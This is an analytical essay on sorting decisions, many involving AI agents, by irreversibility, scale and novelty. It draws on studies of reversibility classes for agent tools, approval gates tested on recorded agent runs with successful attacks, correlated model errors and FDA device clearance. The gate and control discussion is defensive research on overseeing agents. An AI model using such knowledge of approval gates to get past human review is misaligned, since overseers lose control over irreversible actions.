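σ² ÷ (1 − α²).

Many systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they near a tipping point. In a simple model of this, each measurement's deviation from equilibrium is α times the previous deviation plus random noise with variance σ², and slower recovery means that α is closer to 1. The variance of the measurements is σ²/(1 − α²), which is about 1.3 times σ² when α is 0.5, 5.3 times when α is 0.9, and 50 times when α is 0.99. Someone who doesn't understand the system can therefore look for growing fluctuations and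 for measurements that increasingly resemble the ones just before them, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation.

Researchers have found these patterns outside models. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, in which autocorrelation rose before every one, and brain recordings in which variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. They also list ways the signals fail. A rare extreme event can push a system over a threshold that it wasn't approaching. Detecting the pattern may take a long series of measurements, and an unrelated trend can imitate it. Even a genuine signal doesn't show when the change will come, and it may appear too late to act.

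The evidence from the ancient climate is further weakened because researchers picked those eight periods for the abrupt change that followed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this with a Californian criminal case, *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. A court convicted the man who matched it, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. Even if a match is very unlikely for any one innocent person, several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

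To see whether the same error affects warning signs, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that recovers if it is above a certain size and dies out if it falls below it. They kept conditions constant, so nothing was driving the population towards the threshold and any collapse happened by chance. They then examined the period just before collapse in 266 runs. Many showed a much stronger rise in variance or autocorrelation than runs that hadn't collapsed. An analyst who saw only the collapsed runs would have wrongly concluded that changing conditions were driving the population towards the threshold. A population that dies out by chance has to fall quickly through a series of bad steps, which looks like critical slowing down.

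Boettiger and Hastings count the warnings as false even though those populations did collapse, because at the time of the forecast the populations were still more likely to recover than to die out. A method that fitted a specific model of an approaching threshold gave no false warning in any of the 266 runs, though they don't claim that it is immune to the problem. Their *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that error rates for common indicators "can be quite severe" even under favourable assumptions. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any large chance fluctuation can mislead an analyst into giving a false warning, whether or not a collapse follows.

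Looking for common features only among famous lock-ins can make those features seem more predictive than they are. Suppose 1,000 public bodies adopt AI systems, 20 find they can never leave, and 18 of those 20 had signed long contracts. If half of the other 980 had also signed long contracts, then 508 bodies had them, and only 18 of those, or about 3.5 per cent, became stuck. That is higher than the 2 per cent rate for all 1,000 bodies, so a long contract is a warning sign, but a much weaker one than 18 out of 20 suggests.

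The statistical signals are of little use for sorting decisions because they require regular measurements of a system that is already changing, and a society considering a new choice has no such measurements. The signals could help people monitor a change after they have made it, although this is harder with people than with lakes. Scheffer and colleagues point out that when traders discover a pattern that predicts the market, they profit from it until it disappears.

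### Sorting software actions by whether anyone can undo them

Irreversibility should be easiest to recognise in software. Engineers have a list of the actions an agent can take, they can repeat an action as often as they like, and a copy usually serves as well as the original. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts such actions into five classes and suggests a rule for the agent in each.

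| Class | The way back | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
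| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action belongs to the class of its least recoverable effect, and an unrecognised action counts as R4. Deliberately sending information to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message, because someone may already have read it. The classes concern only recovery, so an R2 action can still do serious harm before anyone makes up for it.

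Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. They classed 333 tools as changing nothing (R0) and 115 as irreversible (R4). Those 115 are more than half of the 203 tools that change anything.

The makers of such tools can annotate them, for example to state that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable annotations for 481 tools and translated them into classes. These classes differed from their own labels for 118 tools, or about a quarter, and were more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33. Ten tools that they considered irreversible had annotations that put them in R0. Some of the mismatch was unavoidable because the annotations cannot express that someone could compensate for an action.

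Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and reached a rating for 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the project's existing labels. He was stricter in 67 cases and more lenient in six. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, yet he rated only two tools R1. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

The experiments on undoing actions are more troubling. In one, an agent edited a file, and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved original erased both changes in all four versions of the test. A method that compared versions of the file and removed only the agent's edit kept the person's work. When both edits affected the same line, this method stopped without changing the file.

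Databases and version histories had the same problem. Deleting a table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the beginning, but also erased a row that someone had since added. In Git, which programmers use to track changes to their files, a standard undo command worked well in ordinary conditions. But when a colleague had added a later change, the command removed that change from the current history and left the agent's in place. When the agent had acted during a merge of two versions, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

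Waghmare and Sufi also checked where a gate based on their classes would have paused for approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The gate would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that mainly separates reading from writing would have paused before 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have paused 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The gate would have caught the 11 additional actions only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

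The researchers acknowledge these limits. They drafted the labels with AI assistance. The only reviewer is a coauthor, and for 139 of his 148 ratings he approved an AI system's proposals in batches. The 75 matches therefore don't measure accuracy or independent agreement. In one case, the AI system suggested that a browser search tool was harmless, missing that it could write to a file. The experiments used invented files with one person writing at a time, and the recorded runs came from a single model. Nobody tested the gate on live agents or measured whether it prevents harm.

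So the counts of disagreement are weak evidence of how often people will misclassify actions. The undo experiments are better evidence, because one counterexample refutes the claim that an undo command always works.

### From software to public policy

A council that closes its benefits office can't meet the conditions for Waghmare and Sufi's class R1. It can't save a copy of a working office or rehire its former staff without their consent, and by the time it wants to reopen the office, claimants and landlords will have acted on the new system's decisions. Nearly every public decision would count as R3 or R4 on this scale, so people can't use it to identify the ones that need slow deliberation. To do that, they would have to separate reversals that take months from those that take decades.

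The danger to later work does apply to policies. The longer a policy has been in force, the more people rely on it, and reversing it without accounting for them does new damage. If the council simply restored last year's payments, for example, it would cut off everyone who had qualified since.

A label saying whether a software tool's actions are reversible has to cover every future use of the tool, whereas a parliament can examine one choice in detail. But engineers who disagree about an undo command can test it, which a parliament usually can't do. The second difference seems more important, so people should expect to be less certain about whether a social choice can be reversed than about whether a software action can, and should put less trust in any label.

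### Points of no return that come early

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, William MacAskill argues that a ruler can hold power for ever by starting with only enough to gain more time. He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in office for ten years. During those years they find a way to make another 20 very likely, and during the 20 a way to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return might come in the first decade, long before anyone has the means to rule permanently.

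Invented figures show how much the government's survival depends on each period being longer than the last. If it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, and every period lasts ten years, it will almost certainly fall within a few centuries. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, it has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten periods, which span 10,230 years. If the chance of losing power also halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

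Entrenchment can also deepen without at first becoming more lasting. A group might begin by securing only its own position and later fix particular laws or values. MacAskill adds that this can happen without anyone planning it. He thinks a society could reach escape velocity today, given how likely he thinks AI is to match human abilities within the next few years or decades.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that each period of power will provide the means to secure a longer one. Rulers have always used power to gain more of it, but death, rivals and rebellion have still ended their rule. MacAskill offers no historical case that met his condition. AI might remove some of those obstacles, for instance by replacing soldiers who could refuse orders, but that is a forecast. Still, the argument shows how people sorting decisions could easily mistake a ten-year mandate for a reversible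 one because it ends after ten years. They should also ask what its holders could do in the meantime to the courts, elections or armed forces that would have to enforce its end.

MacAskill hopes that careful deliberation could grow in the same way. A country leading in AI might pause development for a month, use that month to decide whether it needs another, and keep extending the pause for as long as it is useful. Britain's annual renewal of income tax and the imagined government's extensions of its rule work the same way. Whether repeated renewal keeps a choice open depends largely on who decides on the next renewal and whether they benefit from approving it.

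### Practical tests

Before sending a step to the fast track, a sorter can ask who would reverse it, with what authority and by what date. "A later government could change it" is too vague. For the benefits office, an adequate answer might be that the head of housing can reopen it without a new vote within three months, before most of the former staff have found other jobs. Public descriptions of AI agents seldom contain such answers. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Forty clearly showed how the agent's use of tools was controlled, but only two clearly showed how anyone would recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly showed how an affected person could challenge it. Their sample wasn't representative, and developers may have unpublished safeguards.

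A decision can prove hard to reverse even when someone has the authority to end it and a date is set for doing so. The person with that authority, such as a head of housing, may leave or refuse to act when the time comes. British income tax meets both conditions, since Parliament can end it and it lapses each year unless renewed, yet Parliament keeps renewing it.

The people responsible can also rehearse some reversals. Engineers can restore a backup to a spare machine, and a council can have its staff decide a week's claims by hand, but nobody can rehearse taking an army back from a ruler who controls it. A rehearsal often reveals a missing password or a forgotten skill while there is still time to fix the problem. But people usually rehearse soon after a change and in calm conditions. The Git command in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments would have passed a rehearsal on an ordinary day and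 then failed during a merge or after a colleague's later change. Rehearsals are more useful when they include work that others have added since the change, and when people repeat them for as long as the reversal is supposed to remain possible.

It also helps to ask who would fight a reversal and how they could stop it. The sorter can list those who will gain money, status or power from the step and check whether any of them would have to approve its reversal. If so, the estimate of how hard the step would be to reverse should include a real chance that they will refuse. But the most important opponents may not exist yet. In 1873 no one could have interviewed the touch typists who would later have had to retrain if the keyboard layout changed. Opposition to a reversal can also be a sign that the original change was good. A side that looks unbeatable may still lose, as the supporters of Prohibition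 did.

Finally, a sorter can look up how similar steps fared. The sample should include every step of a given kind, however it ended, because steps that were quietly reversed rarely become famous. Sampling this way is the best protection against the error that Boettiger and Hastings describe, but relying on past cases would have misled people in both cases above. Parliament had already abolished income tax when Peel revived it, and in 1930 none of the 19 amendments to the US constitution had ever been repealed. Past cases are a guide only while the conditions behind them persist, and some of the choices that AI creates, such as how to treat digital minds, have no close precedent.

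## Judging scale and novelty

Deleting the only copy of last week's canteen menu is as permanent as deleting the only copy of a hospital's patient records, but only the loss of the records is on a large enough scale to call for deliberation.

Scale depends on how many people a choice affects, how badly, for how long, and how far the separate harms share a cause. The first three roughly multiply. If an AI system wrongly cuts 200 tenants' benefits by £300 a month and the council takes three months to notice, the tenants lose 200 × £300 × 3, or £180,000. But a tenant who loses £900 in one winter may also lose her home, which probably wouldn't happen if she lost £9 a month for a hundred months. People also disagree about whether any number of small losses can be as bad as one death. Duration has no natural limit, because lock-in could make a harm last as long as there is anyone to suffer it.

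Correlation, the remaining part, is easy to overlook because it can leave the average number of errors unchanged.

### One error or ten thousand

Suppose a council decides 10,000 benefits claims a year, and each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If many officers make the decisions and their errors are unrelated, the council can expect 100 errors a year. The actual number will rarely be far from that, because the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. The chance of 150 or more errors is roughly two in a million.

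Now suppose one AI system decides every claim, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it misreads a rule that every claim depends on. The expected number of errors is still 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, but in any given year the council has either none or 10,000. Dividing the claims among ten unrelated systems, each with the same 1 per cent chance of failing completely, gives a result in between.

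| Who decides the claims | Expected errors | Chance of 1,000 errors or more | Chance that all 10,000 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers making unrelated slips | 100 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| Ten unrelated systems | 100 | 9.6% | Practically nil |
| One system | 100 | 1% | 1% |

Even a weak correlation between errors matters when there are many decisions. If 10,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of error, and the errors in any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(99 × (1 + 9,999ρ)). A correlation of only 0.01, too small to notice by comparing a few files, raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100.

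These arrangements produce the same number of errors on average, but errors usually do more harm when they arrive together, because people can repair only so many at once. Suppose staff can correct 500 wrong decisions a month. They clear 100 errors in about six days, so the claimants wait three days on average, or 10 months combined. Clearing 10,000 errors takes 20 months, and the claimants wait a combined 100,000 months. Since the chance of such a failure is 1 per cent, the expected wait is 1,000 months, a hundred times as much as with unrelated errors.

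A shared error can be easier to find and correct than unrelated ones. If the system gets every claim wrong, an auditor who checks twenty files will probably notice, and a single correction to the software will stop the error. If officers make unrelated mistakes, twenty files would usually contain none, and finding one would reveal little about the other files. But a shared error is harder to find if it affects only a small group, such as claimants with foreign pensions, because a small sample may include none of them.

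The council's decision to adopt the system, or to change its settings later, therefore deserves scrutiny. A sorter who looks at the refusals one at a time will correctly judge each to be small and send all 10,000 to the fast track.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

The ten systems in the table limit the damage only if their errors are unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

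Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistaken answer keys may explain some of this, since good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Forecasting questions avoid much of that problem because events eventually settle them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 such questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data.

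People who apply to several institutions feel the effect most directly. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If twenty employers had unrelated preferences, about 0.3 per cent of the applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none.

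More recent models show a similar pattern. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from ten developers choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each one before and after post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. It also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants.

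Some of the applicants whom every model rejected were weaker candidates, since the same post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to jobs. The models were also small enough to run on a single processor, and employers may use larger ones. Still, the rejection rate after post-training ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across groups defined by race, sex and age, and Bone and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to age. They contrast this with an earlier study, which found that discrimination by US employers varied widely from firm to firm. An applicant whom one biased employer rejects can try another, but this helps less if both use models with the same bias.

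Critics of algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on one algorithm, often compare it to a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own committee's ranking or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

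An invented case shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0. A committee ranks the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. The algorithm works the same way but ranks them correctly 53 per cent of the time. If both firms use committees, each hires someone worth 6.35 on average. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, it gets 6.47. If both switch, each gets 6.33, and a firm that went back to its committee while the other kept the algorithm would get only 6.31. The shared algorithm does worse than two committees because the firm that hires second repeats the first firm's mistakes, whereas a separate committee would rank the candidates independently.

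The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is right 55 per cent of the time. The theorem shows that such losses are possible, not that they are common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a related model of a hiring market to calculate a limit on the total loss, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers can choose among them.

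These results concern totals and averages, so the same people could still be turned away everywhere. They also cover only markets that work normally, not what happens when every firm's model fails at once. A sorter should therefore ask how many other decisions would go wrong for the same reason as this one, and shouldn't assume that a second supplier makes that number much smaller.

### Two legal measures of scale

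Legislators have already had to set numerical thresholds for scale to decide which AI companies owe extra duties. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the European Commission that the presumption is wrong.

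A developer can usefully calculate this number before anyone uses the model, but it measures the effort of building a model, not how many people depend on it. The line would include a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and used by a dozen laboratories, but not one trained with a quarter as many that screens every tenancy application in a country. The Act lets the Commission designate smaller models, partly on the basis of how many users they have. As training becomes more efficient, models of a given ability can also fall below the line. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the computation needed to train a model of given ability was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^25 operations would take about a ninth as many two years later.

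California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to measuring harm. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

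These figures cover number and severity, but because they apply to a "single incident", they measure poorly the harms that build up over many separate decisions. An AI system that wrongly refuses 10,000 people their benefits over a year may cause some of them to lose their homes without destroying any property or directly injuring anyone. The definition also doesn't account for how long a harm lasts. And a developer has to forecast casualties, whereas it can add up the computation it uses.

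For most AI-enabled decisions, a sorter can use a simpler count, the number of cases the system will decide before anyone is likely to notice a mistake. If a system decides 400 claims a day and the office audits it every 30 days, a mistake could affect up to 12,000 claimants before the next audit. Monthly audits may be too rare for such a system, even if nobody can say how likely it is to fail.

### Three kinds of novelty

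All these estimates of scale rely on experience, which may be missing in different ways. A choice is statistically novel when its inputs are unlike past data, practically novel when nobody has past cases to forecast the results from, and morally novel when people have no settled judgment about how to value those results.

Software can detect statistical novelty by comparing new inputs with old ones. Suppose past claims came from households with 2.5 members on average and a standard deviation of 1.2. A claim from a household of nine is (9 − 2.5) ÷ 1.2, or about 5.4, standard deviations from the average, so the system can flag it for a person to review. More elaborate methods can detect unusual combinations of individually common features, such as a 19-year-old with a widow's pension. A flag doesn't show whether the difference matters. A new typeface on a scanned form may trigger one, and the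 system may miss false claims because fraudsters try to make them look ordinary.

A choice can be practically novel without any unusual inputs. When the first council in a country closes its benefits office and lets an AI system decide claims, this year's claims may look just like last year's, and a detector of unusual inputs would flag none of them. An unusual input can also call for a routine decision. A claim from a household of nine is rare, but if the rules plainly cover it, an officer knows what to do.

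Moral novelty is even harder to detect from data. Suppose an agent in a data centre is about to delete a stored AI system. The data centre deletes thousands of files an hour, so the command looks normal. But if the stored system might be able to suffer, there is no agreement on whether deleting it harms anyone. More records of similar deletions wouldn't help, because they would only show that people had treated those deletions as routine. A detector needs examples that people have labelled as serious or harmless, and in morally novel cases people don't know which label is right.

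Asking several language models whether a choice is acceptable could help detect moral novelty, since disagreement among them would be a useful warning. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the matter is settled, because models from different developers share so many of their errors. If ten models answer that there is nothing wrong with deleting the stored system, that may be little more evidence than one model's answer.

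Engineers can build agents that stop under conditions set in advance. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent pause when it lacks a required input, can't confirm that an assumption is true, or has no clear approval for a major step. If told to give Sarah a bonus, for example, it should ask which Sarah and how much. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. In scenarios where the agent was authorised to proceed, usability was 75 to 92 per cent.

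But an instruction can be complete, confirmed and approved and still raise a moral question nobody has considered. An engineer who has the right permissions and gives the exact name of the AI system to delete would pass all three checks. The agent will stop only if somebody has already noticed the question and written a rule that such deletions need review.

### How likeness hides novelty

Whether a choice has precedents depends on how people describe it. A council that replaces its benefits staff with a language model can call this "adopting new office software", which councils have done thousands of times, or "letting a machine decide who can pay the rent", which very few have done. People who want a quick decision have a reason to choose the description with more precedents. US medical device law gives them a formal procedure for doing so.

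The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices partly by novelty. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to submit evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure. Most others use a faster route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.

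At the FDA's request, a committee examined this route for the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It pointed out that equivalence shows only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The original predicates were devices already on sale when Congress created the system in 1976, and nobody had systematically tested them. The committee concluded that the FDA could not make 510(k) a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as equivalence remained the standard.

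The Institute of Medicine also explains that a 1990 law lets makers use newer devices as predicates too, so they can build a chain in which each device is judged similar to its predecessor. If each device may be a tenth more powerful than its predecessor, after eight steps the latest device can be 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times as powerful as the first, although no reviewer has compared those two.

The same law allows the FDA to ask for clinical evidence when a device has new technology. In the fiscal years 2005 to 2007, about 15 per cent of the submissions the FDA decided for moderate- and high-risk devices had new technological features, and it found 99.5 per cent of those equivalent. This doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong about any of them. The committee stressed that it saw no public-health crisis and wasn't suggesting that any device on sale was unsafe, but it complained that nobody had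 enough information to be confident either way.

The committee wanted Congress to replace the 510(k) process once the FDA had gathered enough information to design a better one. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, disagreed. According to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*, he said the FDA was open to other proposals but that many of the findings matched changes it was already making. The professional society RAPS (2011) reported that he told a public meeting the process has a role and "needs some fine-tuning". A reasonable argument for keeping it is that most new devices are small changes to old ones, and full trials for all of them would leave reviewers less time for more novel devices. But this doesn't answer the committee's objection that similarity to an untested device is not evidence of safety.

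The 510(k) route survived, and nearly all medical AI now goes through it. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. The FDA had cleared 1,553 of them (96.2 per cent) through 510(k). The share that went through De Novo or premarket approval fell from 26.2 per cent in the years up to 2015 to 2.9 per cent from 2023 onwards. In 2018, for example, the FDA used De Novo for software that alerts stroke teams when a brain scan suggests a blocked artery. It has since cleared 85 submissions in the same product category through 510(k).

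Alshahrani says these figures aren't in themselves a sign of weak oversight, since 510(k) is the normal route for moderate-risk devices. First-of-a-kind products should also become rarer as a field matures. But this explanation holds only if the predicates resemble the new products in the ways that matter. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2024. Of 141 different predicates, 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices, so many makers apparently compared an AI product with one that had no AI. A study of AI for intensive care, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, describes three products whose predicates were for different medical conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

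Device makers have a strong incentive to argue that a new product is like an existing one. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. Some of that gap exists because unfamiliar devices take longer to review, but a company that can plausibly claim a predicate will still want to. The FDA could weaken this incentive by comparing each new device with the last one in its chain of predicates that was tested on patients, however many clearances ago that was. A council could do the same with its software by comparing the current version with the last one it examined properly.

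### Whether novelty matters in its own right

Novelty may not deserve a separate test. On one view, it is only a sign that people may be wrong about the scale of a choice or how hard it would be to reverse. Nobody thinks an office should deliberate for a month before trying a new kind of meeting-room booking system, because the worst result is a few double bookings. If the estimates of scale and reversibility for two choices are the same and equally uncertain, slowing one because it is new seems arbitrary.

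The council's formula for when to wait supports this view. Novelty makes it harder to estimate how likely a bad result is and how hard it would be to reverse, but it adds nothing else to the formula. A sorter who raises both estimates because a choice is unfamiliar, and then adds a penalty for novelty, counts the same worry twice. This would hold back new medicines and other improvements for no good reason.

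One reply is that people can allow for a known uncertainty but not for a possibility they have never thought of. The engineers who tried to remake Fogbank, the American warhead material, had no reason to estimate the chance of missing an impurity nobody knew about. In an unfamiliar case, the lack of precedents may be the only sign that an estimate leaves something out. This is a good reason to ask about novelty separately, but it still treats novelty as a clue to hidden harm.

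The first decision of its kind also influences later ones, as the FDA's 2018 decision about stroke software did, but scale already includes this influence if the sorter counts the decisions that will follow from the first.

Moral novelty provides a better argument. Two officials might agree on every fact about deleting a thousand stored AI systems, including what the systems can do and whether anyone keeps copies, and still not know whether the deletion is a serious harm or harmless. This can be described as uncertainty about severity, but it differs from uncertainty about a fact, which people can often reduce by running a trial or waiting for news. A trial deletion would teach the officials nothing, because they already know what will happen and disagree about how much it matters. If anything can settle the question, it is argument among people with the authority to decide it, which takes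 time.

The sceptical view seems right for statistical and practical novelty. When a choice is unfamiliar, a sorter should consider worse outcomes than usual and let the choice proceed if even those would be small and easy to repair. Moral novelty needs its own test because it can make the tests for scale and reversibility impossible to apply. Until people decide whether a digital mind counts morally, the sorter can't tell how many individuals its deletion affects, and it is already unclear whether the deletion can be reversed because the status of restarted copies is unsettled.

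## Setting the threshold between fast and slow

After judging how irreversible, large and novel a decision is, a sorter still has to combine those judgments into one answer, fast or slow. She could slow down every decision that meets any one criterion, slow down only those that meet all three, or add up a score.

### Combining the criteria

Suppose an office rates each decision from 0 to 10 on each criterion and counts 7 or more as meeting it. Its scoring rule adds the ratings and sends any total of 15 or more to the slow track. With invented ratings, the three rules sort five decisions like this:

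| Decision | Irreversibility | Scale | Novelty | Any one | All three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of last week's canteen menu | 10 | 0 | 0 | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Delete the only copy of a hospital's patient records | 10 | 8 | 0 | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Delete the first greeting an office's new chatbot wrote | 10 | 0 | 8 | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Change a familiar setting in a national benefits system | 3 | 10 | 0 | Slow | Fast | Fast |
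| Put an army under AI command | 9 | 10 | 9 | Slow | Slow | Slow |

The any-one rule holds back all five, including the deletion of a lunch menu. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a rule of this kind for AI agents, in which people review "high-impact, irreversible, external, novel, or low-confidence actions". If each of those five descriptions applied to one action in ten, independently of the others, people would have to review 41 per cent of all actions (1 − 0.9⁵). The real share could be higher, since Waghmare and Sufi classed as irreversible more than half of the software tools that change anything.

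If irreversibility, scale and novelty each applied independently to one decision in ten, the rule requiring all three would slow only one decision in a thousand. It would not slow the deletion of the hospital's records, because deleting a database is not new. Bezos's test for one-way doors would, because it requires only that a decision be consequential and hard to reverse. But his test would not slow the change to the benefits setting, which officials can easily undo, though perhaps not before some tenants have lost their homes.

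A score lets a high rating on one criterion make up for a low rating on another. Refusing such trade-offs can be a mistake. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a traveller who refuses any hotel without breakfast, even if the money saved would buy the best breakfast in town. But in the office's score, being permanent and new wrongly makes up for being unimportant. The chatbot's greeting, which nobody would miss, gets 18 points, while the benefits setting gets only 13.

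Multiplying irreversibility by scale works better, because permanently losing something worthless does no harm. The five products are 0, 80, 0, 30 and 90, and any threshold between 1 and 30 sorts the decisions sensibly. However, a scale rated 8 needn't be twice as large as one rated 4, so the product has a clear meaning only if someone measures losses in money or another common unit.

### Longer lists of criteria

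Some researchers use many more criteria. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that someone might hand to an AI agent, including criticality (how bad a failure would be), uncertainty, reversibility and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result).

They combine these in more than one way. A task may skip their full procedure for delegating work only if it has low criticality, low uncertainty and a short duration. When they discuss how often to interrupt human overseers, though, they would let a task run smoothly if either its criticality or its uncertainty is low. An ordinary transfer of a company's entire savings has high criticality and low uncertainty, so it fails the first rule and passes the second.

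In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses five criteria for AI in software security: consequence, reversibility, verifiability, time-criticality (whether the decision must be made before a competent person could review it) and adversarial exposure (whether an attacker could influence what the system acts on). He would let software act entirely alone only if the action is easy to undo, has minor consequences, can pass an independent check and has little exposure to attackers. When there is no time for review, the software may act within an "action envelope", limits that an accountable person set beforehand, provided the action is easy to undo or check.

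Read literally, that last "or" would let software quickly take an irreversible action as long as somebody could check it. Elsewhere, Ghanem defines the envelope by whether the actions inside it can be reversed. That reading is safer, because checking an irreversible action helps only if the check comes before the action.

Most of the added criteria help estimate the same few quantities, so a single formula can replace much of the list. Uncertainty and exposure to attackers make a quick choice more likely to be wrong, while a good automatic check makes it less likely. Urgency makes waiting more harmful.

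### When deliberation is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that the fast choice is wrong, and L the loss that people couldn't recover if it were, including what they would spend on repairs. Let d be the share of such errors that deliberation would catch, and c the cost of deliberating and waiting. Acting fast loses q × L on average. Deliberating costs c and still lets some errors through, so on average it loses q × L × (1 − d) + c. Deliberation is therefore better when

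q × L × d > c.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a hospital's records to a new system and erase the old one. There is a 2 per cent chance that the move will lose records, at a cost of $5 million. Deliberation would catch 60 per cent of such errors and cost $10,000. The expected gain is

0.02 × $5,000,000 × 0.6 = $60,000,

which is six times the cost, so the hospital should go slow.

Now suppose that a shop's AI system refuses a customer's $200 refund, that it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that customers it wrongly refuses never get their money back. A review would again catch 60 per cent of the errors and cost $15. The expected gain is

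0.05 × $200 × 0.6 = $6,

so the shop should let the refusal stand, even though an error is more likely here than at the hospital. Reviewing refunds would be worthwhile only if more than 12.5 per cent of refusals were wrong. For the hospital, the equivalent figure is a third of 1 per cent.

What counts as one decision matters as much as the figures. Suppose the shop is choosing a setting that will govern 10,000 such refusals, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the setting is wrong for all of them. Then L is $2 million and the expected gain from deliberating is $60,000. The shop should therefore deliberate on the setting and not on the individual refunds.

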